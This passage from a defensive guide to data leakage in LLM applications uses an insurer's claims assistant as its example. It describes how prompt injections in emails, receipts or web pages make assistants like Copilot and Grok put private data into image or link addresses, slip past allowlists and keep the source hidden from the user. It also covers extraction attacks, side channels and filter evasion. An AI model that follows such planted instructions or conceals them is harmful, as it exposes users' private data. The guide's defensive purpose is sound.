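The attacking program also used the scores to choose which messages to keep and improve. A message that drew out an encoded secret scored zero, so nothing in the scores led the program to keep it. The experiment is good evidence that an exact filter stops exact copies under long attack, but it doesn't measure how often a disguised secret would get past.

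Deep and colleagues also write that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, which is true of each one used alone. When these defences were combined without the output filter, there were 23 small leaks in 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.10 and an exact copy of one secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret was copied exactly in that test either.

The problem doesn't appear to be limited to Gemini. In tests with no defence beyond the providers' default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so within 300. Each model played both attacker and target, so Claude may have taken longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

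Six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product. The experiment included only attacks, so it gives no rate of false alarms, which any buyer would want to know. If the insurer's system prompt contains the emergency phone number, a filter that blocks pieces of the prompt may also block a correct answer to a customer whose ceiling is leaking. Checking answers against a list of the actual secrets would avoid this.

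An exact filter works best on secrets such as random login tokens, because they should never appear in an answer. These secrets shouldn't be in the prompt either. The program that looks up claims can hold the database password, so the model only has to request the lookup. The filter is still worth having, since a developer may leave a password in the prompt by mistake.

### Using a picture to find its record

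Users can search a store of captioned images with a picture. Anyone who has a copy of a stored picture can submit it, and the search will almost certainly return the original with its caption.

In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) tested this on three small open models and four sets of images. They first asked the models whether a submitted picture was among those the search had returned. Half of the test pictures were in the store, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the models were right 89–99% of the time. Even a "yes" can reveal personal data if the store belongs to, say, a cancer clinic.

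Al-Lawati and Wang then asked for the caption. The best model returned it word for word for 83.5% of ordinary web photos. On medical images, the three models did so only 37.5–45.1% of the time, because a second ranking step that compared pictures with captions often dropped the right picture before the model received it. When they removed that step, the rate rose to 54–78%.

An instruction in the system prompt to refuse such questions had no effect on any of the models. Al-Lawati and Wang also used five other models to screen the requests. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 flagged the request for a caption as unsafe, while GPT-4o let it through. None of the five flagged the question about whether the picture was in the store, which sounds like an innocent request to compare images.

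Suppose the insurer stores damage photos with its claims handlers' notes as captions. A neighbour with the same photo of the flooded stairwell, perhaps from the building's group chat, could submit it and ask for the note. Rotating the stored photos made matches much harder for the models to recognise, but would probably disrupt legitimate searches too. The insurer should apply the same access filter to pictures as to text.

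### Personal data in the reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps may include details from the fraud team's note, even if the final answer is only that a claim is under review. If the application shows the steps to the customer, the customer can read those details there.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat personal data from the prompt. They gave six models an invented detail, such as a name or a card number, and then asked for it. They ran 100 tests per model for each of 11 types of detail, and counted any repetition as a leak because the assistant was not supposed to restate personal data. The models repeated the detail in 52.3% of tests when asked plainly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. For social security numbers, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate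 from 4% to 100% with Llama 3.3 and from 0% to 51% with Claude Opus.

We can't infer much about ordinary conversations from these rates, because the test prompts explicitly requested the data. A customer who tells the assistant her phone number and asks for it back probably wants to see it. She is harmed only if someone else reads the conversation, for instance on a shared computer.

The effect of reasoning is also hard to isolate. The step-by-step request told the model to recall the earlier conversation and fill in a field for the final answer, and having a field to fill encourages the model to supply a value. When Ahrend and colleagues varied the number of tokens available for reasoning, most models leaked far more as soon as they could reason at all, but hardly more with a larger allowance. We would expect that pattern if the form of the request mattered more than the amount of reasoning.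 OpenAI's o3 was an exception, with a leak rate that climbed from nearly zero to 53% as the allowance grew, partly because small allowances cut its responses short.

In either case, the application should treat the reasoning as output. It can keep the steps on the server or run the same checks on them as on the answer. Checking only the answer would miss most of what these models repeated in their reasoning.

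### Text from the training data

Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it learns from. If a passage appears on thousands of web pages, the model may predict each next word so reliably that it reproduces the passage word for word when given the opening. Researchers call this memorisation. A model can memorise the home address on a widely copied letterhead as easily as a famous poem. It is less likely to memorise a detail that appeared only once, but it can.

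In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr extracted gigabytes of training data, some of it personal, from models already in public use, according to *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (Langiu, 2026). Those models had undergone safety training, so the result shows that such training can leave memorised text extractable. It does not measure how often this happens in 2026 models, which have different training data and defences.

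The risk is probably smaller for the claims assistant than for a general chatbot. *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models reproduced less memorised text when they had retrieved documents to answer from. The insurer can't remove memorised text from a rented model, but it can choose a contract that forbids the provider from training on its requests. Otherwise, today's claim letters could end up in a later model's training data.

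The source of a leaked detail is often hard to identify. Some studies of leaks from retrieved documents used emails from the energy company Enron, a public collection that models may also have seen in training. Panebianco and colleagues point out that such studies can't cleanly separate leaks of retrieved documents from leaks of training data. A model may also invent a phone number that happens to belong to a real person.

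### Guessing is not disclosure

A model can also infer personal facts that its context doesn't state. Langiu cites a study by Staab and colleagues in which models inferred personal attributes with high accuracy from text that seemed harmless. If a customer writes, "I came off the night shift on the ward and found the kitchen under water, the day before my son's final exams," the model may conclude that she is a nurse in her forties with a teenage child.

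The model guessed this information from the customer's message, so no record was leaked. Redacting names and numbers from the message wouldn't prevent the guess, and an output check that compares the answer with the insurer's files wouldn't find it there. The guess may also be wrong, which is worse if someone uses it to judge her claim. The remedy is to limit what the application asks the model to produce. An assistant that explains insurance cover doesn't need to profile the customer, and the insurer shouldn't store a profile if the model writes one anyway.

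### Finding personal data in an answer

Fixed patterns and model judges can check an answer for personal data, as they do with a user's message. A third option is a named-entity model, a small model trained to mark words that refer to things such as people, companies and places.

Ahrend and colleagues compared all three, along with a simple text classifier, on the output of their six models. Recall is the share of personal data that a detector finds. F1 combines it with precision, the share of flags that are right:

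F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if precision is 90% and recall is 50%, F1 is 0.64. In the last column, card and social security numbers count nine times as much as names and jobs, and contact details and dates of birth count three times as much.

| Detector | Recall | F1, all types equal | F1, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41.4% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
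| Simple text classifier | 32.1% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 (named-entity model) | 56.0% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49.2% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 84.8% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The study gives F1 instead of separate precision figures, so it doesn't show how many harmless answers each detector would block. Its recall formula also counts the share of personal data that leaked, although the results treat a higher value as better. The ranking of the detectors is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

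Claude Opus found the most sensitive data overall, but GLiNER2 was better at finding the data that would do the most damage. GLiNER2 was also more consistent, with a risk-weighted score of at least 0.62 on all six models, while the Opus judge scored 0.998 on Llama's output and 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's. An insurer that chose its detector by testing it on one model would have to test again after switching models.

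Patterns did badly partly because the set covered only seven of the 11 types. It had none for names, sex, job titles or companies, so even perfect patterns would have found at most 64% of the data if all types counted equally. Some patterns were also very crude, such as the one for social security numbers, which looked for a hyphen.

A better pattern for card numbers would use their checksum. Names are harder, partly because some are also ordinary words and partly because whether a name belongs in an answer depends on who is reading it. "Tom Hale's claim was approved" is fine to show to Tom Hale, but it is a leak if his neighbour is the one logged in. The text is the same in both cases, so a detector that examines only the text can't tell them apart.

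The application can tell them apart because the login identifies the customer. The detector can mark every name, address and claim number in the answer, and the application can then compare each one with the customer's own file and the passages she is allowed to read. Her plumber's name would pass, but the neighbour's would trigger a block or a review. Spelling variants will cause some false alarms, and the check will miss any name the detector overlooks.

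Filtering answers against a complete list of sensitive items is simpler and works for the login token, but not for personal data. Panebianco and colleagues explain that nobody has a complete list of personal data, only some examples from past conversations. "The baker opposite the station" identifies a person, but no developer would think of adding that phrase to a list.

Their system therefore learns from examples. It groups past questions and answers by meaning, and a person labels one typical exchange in each group. The system then applies that label to the whole group and trains a classifier on the labelled exchanges. The classifier scored 0.97 for personal data leaks and Llama Guard scored 0.84, on a scale that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Panebianco and colleagues built the test set themselves, and Llama Guard is a general safety classifier,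 so the gap may be smaller against a detector made for personal data.

### Catching the attempt before the answer

A check can also look for attempts to extract hidden text before the model writes anything. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, append to the input a fixed sentence saying that the model will now disclose its prompt. The software reads the probability the model assigns to each token in that sentence, and a tiny neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score. The method works because the probabilities differ between ordinary questions and extraction attempts.

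Zhang and colleagues compared the method with two text classifiers, PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard, on Llama 3.1 8B, using a different collection of attacks from the one they had trained on. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the method caught 96.3% of attacks. PromptGuard-2 caught 33.3% as released and 85.4% after further training, while PIGuard caught 66.7% as released and 87.2% after further training. The method added about 10 milliseconds per request, compared with over two seconds for a model judge.

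The insurer might not be able to use it, because it requires the model's probabilities for the input tokens, which a provider may not supply. A 5% false alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking, because attacks are rare. In the main tests on system prompts, the harmless examples were general factual questions, which look nothing like an extraction attempt. A customer's question such as "What did you just say about my excess?" may be harder to classify.

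No such check would catch an accident, as when a customer asks why her payment is late and the assistant mentions the insurer's suspicion.

### How much should stay hidden?

In its August 2026 list, OWASP replaced "System Prompt Leakage" with "Hidden Context Exposure", which the training company SecureFlag describes as covering everything in the context that the user isn't shown. The new entry ranks eighth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Developers should assume that users can discover all of this hidden context, and should keep passwords, database connection details and descriptions of internal roles out of it. According to SecureFlag, an exposed prompt usually does harm because it contains a password or because the application relied on the model to enforce a rule that code should have enforced, not because of its wording.

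Some of the system prompt is still worth keeping confidential. Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers can learn from it which rules take priority and where the exceptions are. If the insurer's prompt allows the assistant to explain burglary methods to burglary victims, anyone who reads it will know to pose as a victim. Business rules can be even more sensitive. The insurer can replace a leaked password in minutes, but if fraudsters learn that it pays claims under €750 without an inspection, they will file many false claims just below that amount.

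The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OWASP warns against depending on secrecy, but it doesn't require developers to publish their prompts. An instruction not to reveal the prompt is easy to add and may deter casual users. Developers can test for dependence on secrecy by asking what would happen if the whole prompt became public. If the only harm would be embarrassment, the instruction is enough. If someone could use the prompt to open the claims database or get a payment, the design is wrong.

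The €750 limit fails that test, so it belongs in code that runs after the conversation, where the model never receives it. Customers could still discover the limit by comparing their experiences. If the insurer also inspects a random one in 20 of the smaller claims, a fraudster who knows the limit can't be sure of avoiding an inspector.

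## What can leak without appearing in the answer?

An output filter checks the words a customer will read, but data can also leak through the address of an image, the size and timing of encrypted messages, the speed of a response, or a log that anyone can open. In each case, the visible answer may be correct and harmless.

### Addresses that carry data

A web page contains the addresses of its pictures, not the pictures themselves. As soon as the page loads, the browser requests each picture from the server at its address. An address can include extra text after a question mark:

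```
https://example.com/photo.png?claim=C-1041
```

Many websites use such text to ask for a picture in a particular size. The server receives the whole address, so whoever runs it can find the claim number in its log, even if the picture doesn't exist.

The claims assistant writes its answers in Markdown, which can include images. An instruction planted on a receipt could make the model write an image address on the attacker's server that contains the customer's bank details. Her browser would send those details to the attacker when it loaded the image, and she would notice a broken image at most. Removing scripts from the page doesn't prevent this, because loading an image doesn't require a script.

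A link can carry data in the same way, but normally someone has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security showed that the same product could leak data without the user clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the attack, which is listed publicly as vulnerability CVE-2025-32711. The attacker sent an email to an employee, who didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search put the email into the context along with company documents. Instructions in the email then made Copilot copy sensitive details into the web address of an image and not mention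 the email in its answer.

The attack crossed four trust boundaries.

| Boundary | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| From the stranger's email to the context | Classifier for injected instructions | The email resembled a normal business request to a person |
| From the email to confidential documents | None between texts in the context | Copilot could read whatever the employee could |
| From Copilot's answer to the page | Filter that removed outside links | It missed a less common way of writing them |
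| From the page to the attacker's server | The browser's list of permitted addresses | One permitted service fetched other addresses on request |

The last safeguard was a content security policy, which can limit where a browser loads pictures from. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content to make previews. The browser requested the picture through that service, which passed the picture's address, including the data in it, to the attacker.

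Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips certain links and pictures from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly lets companies keep outside emails out of some answers. Excluding those emails can also make Copilot miss information an employee needs, such as an answer in a supplier's email.

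According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which OpenAI's own servers visited the attacker's address. The user's browser and her employer's monitoring software might therefore have had no record of the visit. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

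### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the system has access to private data, it processes content that an attacker can influence, and it can send data out.

EchoLeak met all three conditions. Copilot could read the employee's mail and files, anyone could email him, and the page loaded pictures. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft. An office assistant can do without pictures from unknown servers, but it is of little use without private data, and many of its tasks involve mail from outside. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

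That list also weakens Reddy and Gujral's claim that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. EchoLeak stood out because the victim didn't have to open or click anything.

The claims assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions even without tools. It has the customer's record, it processes a plumber's receipt, and its answers can contain pictures. Even so, an attack succeeds only if the model follows the planted instruction, which the newest models rarely do. Willison's 2025 statement that an attacker can "easily trick" such a system may be too strong for those models. The conditions are still a quick way to test a design, because they don't depend on which model the insurer uses.

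### Copilot and Grok in 2026

In August 2026, researchers published attacks on two more assistants. The security firm Adversa AI found that when a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to summarise a web page, it could send her conversation, name, approximate location and subscription tier to an attacker. About 40% of 20 attempts worked, according to Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026). With so few attempts, the true rate could be between about 19% and 64%. Most of the other attempts failed because Grok made mistakes in processing the page, not because a safeguard recognised the attack.

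Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. xAI confirmed receipt but gave no date for a fix and didn't answer two reminders in August. The flaw was still unpatched at the end of that month. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, writes that the researchers held back some details because xAI had not acted.

Adversa also tried the technique on Google's Gemini, where it got past some safety rules but couldn't take any data. RBC-Ukraine's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* says this is because Gemini's tool for running code has no direct access to outside websites. So the third of Willison's conditions was missing.

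In the other August case, an attack made a Microsoft assistant give away a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), which calls the product Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Microsoft's advisory lists only Copilot Web, and UNU, a United Nations University website, also places the flaw in the free consumer assistant. According to UNU, the security firm Varonis had reported the flaw in December 2025. Microsoft announced on 18 August 2026 that it had fully fixed the flaw and that nobody had exploited it.

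Microsoft 365 Copilot also had flaws that year, including SearchLeak, which could expose mail and files after a single click on a prepared link. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the attack sent the data out in an image URL through Bing's image search, which the browser's allowlist permitted. EchoLeak's last step was the same but used a different Microsoft service.

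In December, Cato AI Labs described three further attacks that needed only an email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The code sent data out even though Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the flaws behind all three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

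In all these cases, the evidence comes from researchers who looked for a flaw and found one. Their findings show that the channel exists and keeps reopening, but not how often criminals use it. A theft may also go unreported if the only trace it leaves is a broken image.

### Closing the way out

The insurer's safest choice is not to display any pictures from the model's answers. The assistant explains insurance cover, so customers would lose very little. Links are more useful, because a customer may want to open the claim form. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer turning addresses into links. The insurer can keep its links if the model only picks a document, such as "claim form", from a fixed list and ordinary code inserts the address. The model then can't put data in the address.

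An application that must show external images needs an allowlist of addresses. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both bypassed an allowlist through a permitted service that fetched other addresses. The list should name exact addresses, not whole domains, and leave out any service that forwards requests. Somebody has to review the list whenever a listed service gains a feature, and images from any address left off by mistake won't load.

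These rules cover only what the browser loads. If the assistant later gets tools that can open web pages or run code, the insurer will need a similar list on the servers where those tools run. Otherwise, data could leak from those servers, as in ShadowLeak, with nothing unusual appearing in the customer's browser.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can't read a message may still be able to measure it. Browsers and servers encrypt their traffic with a standard called TLS, which conceals the text but not its length. The encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant:

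size of encrypted message = size of original + *C*

Suppose *C* is 30 bytes and the assistant streams its answer one token at a time. "Your", " policy" and " covers" have 4, 7 and 7 characters, counting the spaces, so they travel as messages of 34, 37 and 37 bytes. Anyone on the route, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can record the sizes of these messages and the pauses between them.

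In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested at Microsoft whether the sizes and timing of encrypted traffic reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the traffic. Then they trained classifiers to recognise the topic from these records, holding back 20 of the versions for the test.

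The best classifier for each model scored between 71% and 100% on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Models from Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and OpenAI were among the easiest to classify, with scores of 97% or more. Amazon's Nova models scored 71–78% and Google's Gemini models 82–84%.

A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare conversation among many others, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one conversation about money laundering for every 10,000 about something else. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected 100% precision at 20% recall, which means the eavesdropper would find one in five of the target conversations with no false alarms.

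This projection rests on a small test. If *r* is the recall and *f* the share of unrelated conversations that cause a false alarm, the precision is

*r* / (*r* + 10,000 × *f*)

At a recall of 50%, the projected precision for four of the models falls from 100% to 10.5%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations gives exactly this value. Since 2,340 is a fifth of the 11,716, the test for each model seems to have included only about that many unrelated conversations. If a model raised no false alarms among them, its true false-alarm rate could still be up to 0.13%, by the rule of three. At a recall of 20%, the precision could then be as low as 0.2 / (0.2 + 12.8), or 1.5%.

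Such a low value is unlikely for all 17 models, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The test also used short, similar questions on one topic, so the answers probably resembled one another more than real conversations would. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who follows one customer for weeks can combine many weak signals. A customer who asks about travel cover after a cancer diagnosis has some reason for concern, but the 100% figure overstates what the experiment established.

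McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to make changes, and several never responded. All the results predate these fixes.

The table shows what three countermeasures achieved on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model on which they worked less well than on most others.

| Countermeasure | Classifier's score before | After | Cost |
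|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in jumps |
| Mixing in decoy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

None of them removes the signal. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes current attacks impractical, though better classifiers could change that.

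A provider's padding protects only the connection between the provider and the insurer's server. If the insurer's application passes each token on to the customer's browser as it arrives, an eavesdropper on her café's network can see the pattern again. The application can instead wait for the full answer, pad it to a standard length and send it all at once. An eavesdropper then learns little more than the total time. The customer has to wait a few seconds before any text appears, but the application can also check the whole answer before she reads it.

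### What a fast response reveals

Caching saves providers computing time but can also leak information. If a request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored results and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If all customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guessed text, time the response and learn whether someone else recently sent a text with the same beginning.

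Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for caches shared between accounts in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. If a provider has no shared cache, the two sets of times should look alike.

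Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, which both did so for a text encoder of the kind used in retrieval. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within one organisation, as their documentation said. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI closed the shared cache before publication.

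The audit can miss a cache. It found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, although DeepSeek had a cache with separate storage for each user. The attack works poorly on prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens, and it confirms a guess without revealing any unknown text. Gu and colleagues tried to work out other people's prompts one token at a time and failed, partly because each guess goes into the cache and spoils the next measurement. The risk is greatest when the prompt is a long standard form with a few private entries, because the attacker already knows almost all of the text.

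Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak. Gu and colleagues expect this to add little processing, because different users rarely send long texts with the same beginning. The claims assistant is an exception, because every request starts with the insurer's standing instructions. If these are 3,000 tokens long and 10,000 customers write in a day, separate caches would make the provider process up to 30 million extra tokens, worth up to $90 at $3 per million.

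A cache for each organisation doesn't protect the insurer's customers from each other either, because they all share the insurer's account with the provider. The application can put the standing instructions first, then a random code for each customer, and then everything else. Requests from two customers match only up to the code, so the insurer keeps most of the savings and a customer can't test guesses about her neighbour's letter. The code has to stay the same throughout a conversation, or the provider will reprocess the earlier messages with each request.

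### Wrong customers, open logs and shared links

Ordinary software faults outside the model can also leak conversations. To save money, the application might store answers and reuse them when a question is repeated. If it looks them up by question alone, a customer who asks "What is my excess?" could receive another customer's figure. Looking them up by account number as well prevents this, but the application can then reuse far fewer answers.

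In March 2023, a similar fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced it to a software library that reused connections to a store of user data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. Testing with one user at a time would not reveal this fault. The insurer should run many test customers at once, with a different invented name in each record, cancel some requests midway and search every answer for names from other customers' records.

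Logs are a larger target because they collect everyone's requests in one place. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password, holding over a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. The insurer can restrict access to its logs and redact them, but engineers will then find it harder to work out why an answer was wrong.

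Error messages can copy the same data to other places. If the provider rejects a request because it is too long, a poorly written program may put the entire request into its error report. That report may appear on the customer's screen or go to an outside company that monitors the insurer's software. The customer should receive a short message with a reference number. Engineers can use the number to look up the details in a protected log, although this adds a step to every support call.

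Users also publish conversations themselves, sometimes without realising it. ChatGPT lets people share a conversation through a link, and in 2025 users could tick a box to let search engines find it. OpenAI removed the option that summer after private conversations turned up in search results. An insurer doesn't need to offer public links to claims conversations. If a customer wants to show hers to a relative, the insurer can require a login or make the link expire after a few days.

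### How long requests stay on file

A leak can expose only what someone has kept. Under the standard API terms they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic deleted most requests and answers within 30 days, with exceptions for suspected misuse, legal duties and features that store files or conversations. Approved customers could arrange for the provider to keep nothing, but they lost some features that depend on storage. Providers revise these terms, so the insurer has to rely on the current version and its own contract.

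A court can also override a deletion period. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve answers it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until September.

The insurer decides how long to keep its own logs. At a million requests a day, cutting retention from 30 days to seven reduces the number of requests a thief could take from 30 million to seven million. But a customer may not complain until her claim fails two months later, and staff may need weeks of requests to notice that someone is practising an attack. The insurer can keep each answer in the claims file, with the names and versions of the passages behind it, and delete the full request after a week. Staff could still check what the assistant told the customer about her excess, but they might not be able to find out why.

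## Where should checks stand, and how much do they catch together?

The insurer can't run every check on every request, because each check costs money, takes time and turns away some honest customers. Knowing which failures happen most often helps it choose which checks to run.

### What goes wrong in practice

For its 2026 list of the ten biggest risks, OWASP for the first time compared practitioners' opinions with a record of real failures. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted. The practitioners' vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, so that one unusual year of data can't override the judgement of hundreds of people.

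Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, which includes hallucinations, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident count, and finished seventh. The vote and the incident count were much closer on excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted in OWASP (2026), concludes that companies should start with that risk.

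OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection as a "defense effect". Companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. OWASP thinks practitioners underestimate misinformation, because a false answer can now trigger an action in another program as well as mislead a reader.

Defences could plausibly be keeping the incident count low, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, so Invicti goes too far in concluding from it that the defences are working. A public database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. An injection that a filter stops usually leaves no entry, and neither does one that quietly sends data out through a broken image. A false promise of insurance cover is easier to notice, because the customer finds out when the insurer refuses to pay.

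The counts also don't measure harm. A vulnerability database normally lists a flaw once, no matter how many attackers used it. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry although Microsoft knew of no victims. It was also a prompt injection that disclosed information, so a classifier that had to pick one category could count it under either.

The incident data therefore give the insurer good reason to take ordinary wrong answers seriously, but little reason to worry less about injections. OWASP advises assuming that someone will fool the model and building the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens.

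### Three checks in a row

Suppose the insurer uses three checks and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get past, and two of the checks add nothing.

Even a small shared weakness uses up most of the benefit. Suppose 2% of attacks use a disguise that defeats every check, and the errors are otherwise independent. Each check then misses about 8.2% of the remaining attacks, which brings its total to 10%. The share that gets past all three is

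0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

This is about 20 times the figure for independent checks. A fourth check with the same weakness would lower it only to 2.00%, but one that caught half of the disguised attacks would lower it to about 1%.

If two checks each miss a share *m* of attacks, the share that both miss is *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 between model judges. If two attack filters had the same correlation and each missed 10% of attacks, both would miss 2.9% of attacks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

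Errors are more likely to be independent if the checks examine different things in different ways. Two classifiers trained on the same public jailbreaks will probably miss the same new one, and an injected sentence in a letter can mislead every judge that reads the letter. The letter's wording can't affect a payment rule that looks up the claim in a database instead of reading the letter. The two kinds of check can still fail for the same reason, since a convincing false receipt may fool both the model and the employee whose approval the rule relies on.

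An attacker can try different wordings until one gets past every check, which makes the checks' errors less independent. Multiplying their separate miss rates therefore underestimates how many attacks get through, so the insurer should have testers attack the whole chain and count how many succeed.

False alarms add up too. The table assumes three independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests.

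| The application blocks a request if | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked per million |
|---|---|---|
| A single check flags it (only one in use) | 10% | 10,000 |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.1% | 29,701 |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 298 |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 1 |

Since attacks are rare, the insurer may be better off requiring two flags before blocking a request than blocking on any flag. This would miss more attacks but turn away about 1% as many honest customers. If the three checks always made the same mistakes, every row would match the first.

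### What each position can catch

Suppose a dishonest plumber gives a customer a receipt with a printed instruction to pay claim C-1014, which belongs to someone else. The customer uploads the receipt and asks, "When do I get my money?"

Her question passes the check that runs before the model. This is the best place to catch harmful requests and oversized input, because the insurer hasn't yet paid for an answer.

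A check on the assembled context can read the receipt's text and may flag the instruction. But if the question has 50 tokens and the context 2,000, it processes 40 times as much text on every request as a check on the question alone. The insurer can avoid most of this extra processing by checking each policy page once, when it enters the store, and each letter when it arrives. But those checks would miss an instruction split between two letters that look harmless until the search puts them side by side.

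If the model follows the instruction in the receipt, it may write, "Your payment is on its way." An output check would also pass this sentence. It is better at catching an invented excess, a neighbour's name or a missing safety warning, and can catch these whether an attack, an old document or chance caused them.

The authorisation rule rejects the payment at the point of action because C-1014 isn't this customer's claim. But the rule can't help if the assistant only gives bad advice, because then there is no payment to stop.

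Checks later in the request have more definite questions to answer. An input check usually needs a model, because it takes judgement to tell whether a message is part of a fraud. Later on, code can look up whether C-1014 belongs to this customer. An attacker's wording doesn't affect this code, just as it didn't affect the output filter that withstood thousands of attempts to copy a secret, and engineers can test each of the code's conditions. But code can't decide whether an answer summarises a clause fairly, so the insurer needs a person or a model for that, and both make errors.

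Larry Maccherone of Lumenize doubts that more rules are the answer. He argues in ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent behaves differently on each run. He would rather build systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt. His objection is weak for payments, where a rule only has to check the claim and needn't predict the model's behaviour. It is stronger for advice, because nobody can list every way to give a customer bad advice about a flooded kitchen. The insurer therefore also has to review complaints and correct whatever caused them.

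### When the check itself fails

A moderation service may be down, or a judge model may reply with a paragraph when the application expects "yes" or "no". The application must then either block the request or let it through unchecked.

Suppose three checks are each unavailable for 0.1% of requests, independently of one another. For about 3,000 requests in a million, at least one check will then be unavailable. The application can either block these requests, including the safe ones, or let them pass without the missing check. If it lets them pass, an attacker could make a check fail on purpose, for instance by sending a message so long that the check runs out of time.

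What the application does when a check stops working should depend on the possible damage. A payment can wait until the check works again. For a question about cover, the application can use a simpler filter and switch off payments for that conversation, so the customer still gets an answer. It should never treat an unclear reply from a judge model as approval.

Developers sometimes make this choice without noticing. If a program catches an error, logs it and carries on, the request passes. The insurer can find such cases before launch by switching off each check in turn and watching what the assistant does.

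### Streaming or holding the answer back

Streaming lets the customer start reading early, but she may read a false promise before an output check can stop it. Holding the answer until the check finishes prevents this but makes her wait.

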